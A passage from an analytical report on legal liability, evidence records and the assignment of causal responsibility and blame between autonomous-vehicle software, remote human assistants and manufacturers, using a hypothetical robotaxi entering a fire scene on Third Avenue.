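The directive covers compensation and imposes no fines. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, if the manufacturer's update in March made a car bought in January worse at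 recognising cones, it could not defend itself by showing that the car did not have the defect in January.

Digital services that a product needs to function also count as components when the manufacturer controls them. The directive's recitals give the example of a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A feed of no-go zones is very similar, so a feed that dropped Third Avenue could make the car defective.

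The remote employee's answer is harder to classify because the directive does not cover services as such, and a person's advice is not obviously a digital service. A claimant could argue instead that the system was defective because it showed the employee a poor picture, or because one mistaken answer was enough to send the car into a fire scene. If a defect and an outsider's mistake both contributed, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount and can try to recover a share afterwards.

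Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive gives them help with evidence:

- If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
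- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed.

The company can rebut each presumption. The directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The injured firefighter could claim under it, but the fire brigade would have to recover the cost of its hose under national law, such as Germany's rules on keeper liability.

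### What the records must show

These rules depend on evidence of who did what. A British official has to decide whether the operator wholly caused an infraction, and a German court may have to decide whether the supervisor was negligent. Six records would settle most of these disputes. The last column covers California's data recorder rule, section 1g of the German Act, and the EU's 2022 approval regulation for fully automated vehicles (2022/1426).

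| Record | What it would establish | Which of the three rules covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone version and time of receipt | Whether the closure had reached the car | Germany, as information sent to the car |
| Position estimate | Whether the software placed the car outside the zone | Germany; probably California, before a collision |
| Question to the assistant | What the software had noticed | EU, which logs that the car sent a request |
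| Video the assistant saw | Whether the assistant could have known better | None expressly |
| Answer | Whether a person told the car to proceed | Germany and the EU |
| Vehicle's response | Whether the software followed the answer | Germany, through speed and acceleration; California, before a collision |

California requires an autonomous vehicle to record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. If the car enters a closed area without touching anything, the rule does not require the company to preserve any data. Driving over a hose might count as a collision with an "other object", though a company could dispute that.

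Even when a collision triggers the recorder, 30 seconds may be too short. Suppose the car sends its question, receives an answer 25 seconds later, and hits the hose ten seconds after that. The required recording begins five seconds after the question was sent, so it misses the question. The recording also contains the car's sensor data, while the compressed video that reached the assistant's screen may exist only on a company server.

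The California DMV can request incident records even if there was no collision. After a notice of noncompliance, it may also ask for sensor data and the braking and steering commands. The audio and video mentioned in the rule begin at the start of the police stop, which may be after the violation. The company can also hand over only what it has kept. The safety case, a company's written argument that its system is safe enough, must describe what prompts a request for help, what data the assistant receives, and the average and maximum delay. An investigator could learn from it what the assistant should have seen, but not what was on the screen that evening.

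Germany's rule is better suited to an entry without a crash. The keeper must store the listed data whenever the technical supervisor intervenes, and after accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves and disruptions to operation, so the approval on Third Avenue would leave a record. But if the car didn't detect the cones and drove through without incident, it might trigger none of these conditions, and investigators would lose the evidence that it had missed the zone.

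In Britain, regulations under the 2024 Act could require companies to collect all six records, but the Act itself does not list them. Officials could interview the assistant, although someone who answers hundreds of questions in a shift may not remember one set of cones. The EU's product liability rules encourage companies to hand over records they hold. The rules help less when a record was never made, because the presumption against a company that refuses disclosure applies only to evidence the company has.

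A rule for no-go zones could require recording to start when the car sends a question or enters a zone, and to end when the car leaves. A company could also save the preceding few minutes whenever it later learned that a car had driven through a closure. Three minutes of video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 113 megabytes, so storage is a small obstacle. The car and the server would also need synchronised clocks, because a two-second difference could make the records show the car moving before the assistant answered, even though the car had waited.

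## Causation and blame when control is shared

Complete records might show that the car's software classified the left lane of Third Avenue as open and that the remote assistant agreed. An investigator would still have to work out which error caused the car to enter the closed area. Whether the assistant deserves blame also depends on what a person in that position could have known and done. Whom the public would blame is a separate question, which matters in practice because ordinary people serve on juries and put pressure on regulators.

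### Which error made the difference

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well when only one thing goes wrong. If two errors were each enough to produce the outcome, removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged, so neither counts as a cause.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by asking whether the event would have made a difference if a few other things had also been different. One of their examples is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote decided it, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, each remaining vote would have been decisive. They define the degree of responsibility as

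1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event makes a difference. Each voter in the 11–0 win has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win k is zero, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Now suppose that the car's classifier and the assistant both wrongly answer "clear" at the cones. If the car proceeds only when both answer "clear", correcting either answer would have kept it out, so k is 0 and each error has a degree of 1. If one "clear" is enough for the car to proceed, correcting one answer would have kept it out only if the other had changed as well, so k is 1 and each error has a degree of 1/2.

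The engineer's choice of rule can go into the calculation as a third factor.

| Rule for proceeding | Who wrongly says "clear" | Classifier's answer | Assistant's answer | Choice of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must say "clear" | Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | Both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | Classifier only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The assistant makes the same mistake in the first two rows, but the degree halves because an engineer chose a different rule. In the last row the assistant answers correctly and the car goes anyway, so the choice of rule matters as much as the classifier's error.

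These degrees add up to 2 in the first row and 1½ in the second, so a court could not use them as percentages of the damages. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They add that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not necessarily shrink because another also caused the injury.

A high degree of responsibility after a failure doesn't mean the design is bad either. Under the stricter rule, each error scores 1 because either check alone could have stopped the car. When both checks work, each correct answer scores only 1/2 because the other would have been enough. Under the looser rule, each error scores 1/2 and each correct answer scores 1, because the car stays out only if both answers are right.

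Timing can also change the result. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw is not a cause, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. The same reasoning applies to a car that leaves at the first "clear". If the classifier answers first and the car is already on the hose when the assistant replies, the assistant's mistake has a degree of responsibility of 0.

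### Supervisors who fail to intervene

A supervisor who could have stopped the car but did nothing is harder to classify. Under the but-for test, the failure to veto is a cause, because a veto would have kept the car out of the no-go zone. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. In their account, a supervisor who watches and chooses not to intervene makes no causal difference to that outcome, though watching is still a large part of effective oversight.

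The disagreement matters most when the supervisor had only a second or two. Chockler and Halpern mention a refinement that excludes unreasonable alternatives from the test, and Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a version that accounts for what is normal or typical. If nobody could have understood the scene and pressed the button in time, an analyst can rule out the veto as an alternative, and the supervisor is no longer a cause. The formula cannot determine how many seconds are enough, so the analyst has to set that number from experiments on supervisors.

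Baum and Laux also consider people who act long before the event. In their example, a car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, but a person has already adjusted the distance at which braking starts. They count that adjustment as human control. An engineer has the same kind of control when setting the margin around a no-go zone or the time a supervisor has to object.

### How much the human contributes

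Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's influence over many decisions instead of one. They use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. An outcome as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Their measure is

responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

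where Z is the action the system takes and Y is everything the automation detected, inferred and recommended. The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains once Y is known. If the automation's information fully predicts the action, the human's responsibility is 0. If it doesn't help to predict the action at all, the figure is 1.

As an example, suppose a classifier labels half of all coned-off lanes "open" and half "closed", and an assistant who makes the final decision agrees with 90% of each kind. The car proceeds half the time, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the classifier's answer is known, the odds are 90 to 10, and the remaining uncertainty is

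−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The assistant's responsibility is therefore 47%. It would fall to 8% with 99% agreement and to zero with complete agreement.

The measure captures influence, not care or skill. An assistant who studies every picture and always finds the classifier right scores zero, as does one who approves everything without looking. An assistant who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%. A company could tell the careful assistant from the careless one by planting a few wrong classifications, as suggested earlier for measuring over-reliance.

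Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a hypothetical weapon whose operator makes the final decision to fire. The operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the automation was more than three times as good. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may hold an important role and still contribute very little.

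In this model, an operator in the loop can score the same as one on the loop, because both have the same information and the final say. But the model leaves out time, so it doesn't capture the effect of a slow answer. A car with an operator in the loop waits for the answer, while a car with an operator on the loop keeps driving.

Douer and Meyer later tested the model on people helped by classification systems of varying quality. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they report that the model could predict both how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt, once some systematic biases in behaviour were taken into account.

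### Judging a single decision

An average over many decisions can't be calculated from one accident, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for a single event. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The second rates how reasonable the person's choice was, given everything the person knew.

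In Douer and Meyer's example, an alarm system reports a signal, and the system's past performance implies a 72% chance that the signal is real. The person's own observation implies only a 1% chance. Combining the two properly gives 8%. Because 8% is much closer to the person's estimate than to the machine's, the measure attributes 79% of the information to the person. The person dismisses the alarm, which turns out to be genuine, but Douer and Meyer still rate the choice as fully reasonable.

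That rating depends on the payoffs. In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a needless response loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With the same 8% chance of a real signal, responding becomes the better choice once the penalty for a miss exceeds 220 points. If the signal means a firefighter is kneeling in the lane and a needless response means a short delay, the right penalty is surely well above 220. An assistant who thought there was an 8% chance of a firefighter should keep the car where it is.

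Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also consider the responsibility of the designer who decides when the software requests help. They compare the actual system with one in which a human makes every decision. If the human alone would have been right, they hold the AI and the designer responsible. If the human would also have been wrong, they hold the human responsible when the AI had requested help, and the AI and the designer responsible when it had not.

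One test of this method used chest X-rays, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors. The stand-in alone would have avoided 73 of them. It would have made the other 85 too, but the AI had asked for help with only two of those. Under this method, the AI and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors.

The method suits cases where a car drives between cones without requesting human help, because it directs attention to the mechanism that should have triggered the request. It works less well when the car does request help, because it then assigns responsibility to the human, even if the picture was poor or the time was short. A person with a full view of Third Avenue might have noticed a hose that the assistant missed on a small screen, and the method has no category for that error.

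All the methods so far treat an answer as right or wrong, but speeds and distances vary continuously. A car that hit the hose at 13 m/s might have stopped in time if it had been travelling at 12 m/s, or if the hydrant had been on another street. Counting changes treats these alternatives alike, because each is a single change. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) adds a measure of how far each alternative departs from what happened, which would let an investigator distinguish a slightly lower speed from a hydrant on another street.

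### Four seconds and a yes/no prompt

A harder version of the Third Avenue case shows how blame can differ from causation. The car is still rolling towards the cones when the assistant receives the prompt "Left lane open?" The assistant has four seconds to press "yes" or "no", and the car will brake if no answer arrives. The assistant presses "yes", and the car drives over the hose.

The answer has a degree of responsibility of 1, since without it the car would have stopped. To calculate blame, Chockler and Halpern instead average the degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, a firing squad of ten has one rifle with live bullets, and nobody knows which rifle it is. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree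 of blame of 1/10.

If the assistant saw a 2% chance of a hose in the lane, the degree of blame for pressing "yes" is 0.02. A lawyer for the fire brigade might argue that the assistant should have opened the side camera, which would have raised that chance to 90% and the blame to 0.9. Chockler and Halpern describe the same dispute over a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. The lawyer's argument would be strong if the assistant had a minute to answer, but four seconds was probably too short to open the camera and understand the picture. The engineer who chose the time limit had far longer to find out how often people answer such prompts wrongly.

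#### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the things that learning machines do. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, but a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither can predict, even in principle. Matthias concludes that neither can be responsible for that behaviour. On this view, society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

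The argument helps the assistant, who could not predict that the classifier would misread these particular cones, but it is a much weaker defence of the company. Nobody can predict which car will misread which cones, but a company can predict that some cars will, and after the freeway entries of April and May 2026 Waymo had direct evidence of it. A company can be to blame for running cars with a known weakness even if each failure is a surprise. The gap may also be a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

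#### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes preventing such gaps in responsibility through design. Its "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Its "tracing" condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

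The Third Avenue car fails the tracking condition. The company wants its cars to keep clear of firefighters' equipment, and the hose was a relevant fact, but neither affected what the car did. The tracing condition is almost too easy to meet, because the log contains the assistant's "yes". If a name in a log were enough, a company could meet the condition by hiring people only to press buttons. A trace is more useful if it continues to the person who set the four-second limit and chose the question in the prompt.

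Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the idea of meaningful human control ambiguous and tries to make it easier for designers to apply. People also disagree about whether a person has to exercise control at the moment of action. The American delegation that Firlej and Taeihagh quote on reflexive button-pressing added that automation can itself carry out human judgment. A keep-out geofence that someone drew carefully an hour earlier may reflect more human judgment than an approval given in four seconds.

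#### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and the media coverage of them. A "moral crumple zone" describes cases in which people assign responsibility for an automated system's actions to a person who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but according to a summary from EPIC, an ethnography organisation, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

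The assistant in this example fits the description quite well, because the company chose the camera view, the wording and the time limit, yet the log makes the failure look like one person's mistake. But the assistant could safely have pressed "no" or let the time run out. If that would only have caused a short delay, an assistant who was unsure should have done it. The assistant would have a stronger excuse if the company penalised assistants for stopping cars, or if stopping was also dangerous.

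The concept should not excuse every remote worker who makes a mistake. In the Austin school bus case, the car had already stopped, and the assistant could have waited. Elish's cases came from high-profile accidents, so they illustrate the pattern but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

### Whom people blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people shift blame from machines to humans. In the main study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine, which gave four kinds of car, and each participant read about only one.

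Participants read two stories in which a pedestrian died. In one, the main driver wrongly kept the car on course and the backup failed to steer away, so both made an error. In the other, the main driver was right to stay on course, but the backup swerved into a pedestrian. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. The answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

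| Main driver and backup | Both err: main | Both err: backup | Only backup errs: main | Only backup errs: backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, machine | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |
| Machine, human | 57 | 73 | 16 | 87 |
| Human, human | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |
| Machine, machine | 68 | 69 | 22 | 81 |

When only the backup driver made an error, participants rated a human and a machine about equally. When both drivers made errors, participants gave the machine a lower rating if its partner was human. Either driver could have saved the pedestrian in this second case, so each error has a degree of responsibility of 1, but participants did not treat the two errors as equal.

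A second study, with 779 people, included cars with a single driver. A machine that failed to steer away scored 76 when driving alone, 60 as the main driver with a human backup, and 49 as the backup to a human. In a third study, with 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and it made no significant difference whether the driver was human or machine. The main finding may therefore apply only to clear mistakes.

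Participants did not think the machines were less competent than the humans, so different expectations of skill do not explain the result. Awad and colleagues do not settle on a reason, but they suggest that people may be unsure what it means to blame a machine. If so, the effect could fade as machines become more familiar. They also warn that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when a human has also made a mistake, and suggest that safety regulation may have to compensate.

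The result matters for no-go zones because a company can influence which story the public hears. If the classifier and the assistant both misread the cones on Third Avenue, the accident resembles the story in which human and machine both err, and the assistant's mistake may reduce the blame on the software. The Austin incident is closer to the story in which a human backup overrides a correct machine, since the car had stopped correctly before a person gave the wrong answer. In the experiment, the human in that story scored 87 and the machine scored 16.

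These figures may not apply directly to remote staff, because the human in the experiment sat in the car and could take the wheel, and the surveys date from 2017, before robotaxis were common. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. People might therefore blame an assistant hundreds of miles away less than someone in the car. On the other hand, it is easier to blame someone for an explicit "yes" recorded in a log than for failing to grab the wheel.

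### How responsible supervisors feel

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied the supervisors' own sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, the software left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

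People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. The restrictions improved decisions only when they left a single action, and so no real choice.

A yes/no prompt offers a choice, so it may leave a supervisor feeling fully responsible even if the picture gives little basis for choosing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". In their study, participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection could not save the drone. If a car can wait safely at the cones, "no" is a real choice, and the prompt should show the assistant what the car will do after each answer.

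These participants were remote supervisors, but they judged only themselves, the AI and its developer. Awad and colleagues measured how outsiders assign blame, but none of the people being judged worked remotely. An experiment could ask outsiders to assign blame in the Third Avenue story, varying the assistant's location, the time allowed and the wording of the prompt.

Methods from two recent studies of other AI systems could be applied to vehicles. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presents participants with a bank-account hacking to which a human and an AI both contributed, and asks separately about causation, blame and foreseeability. Asking these questions separately about the vehicle case would show whether people who consider the assistant a cause also accept that four seconds was too short to foresee the harm. *Blaming the Machine,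 Billing the Victim?* (2026) has mock jurors allocate fault among the victim, the AI's user and the organisation that deployed it. In a vehicle version, jurors could divide the cost of the hose between the assistant and the company, first with a four-second limit and then with a one-minute limit.
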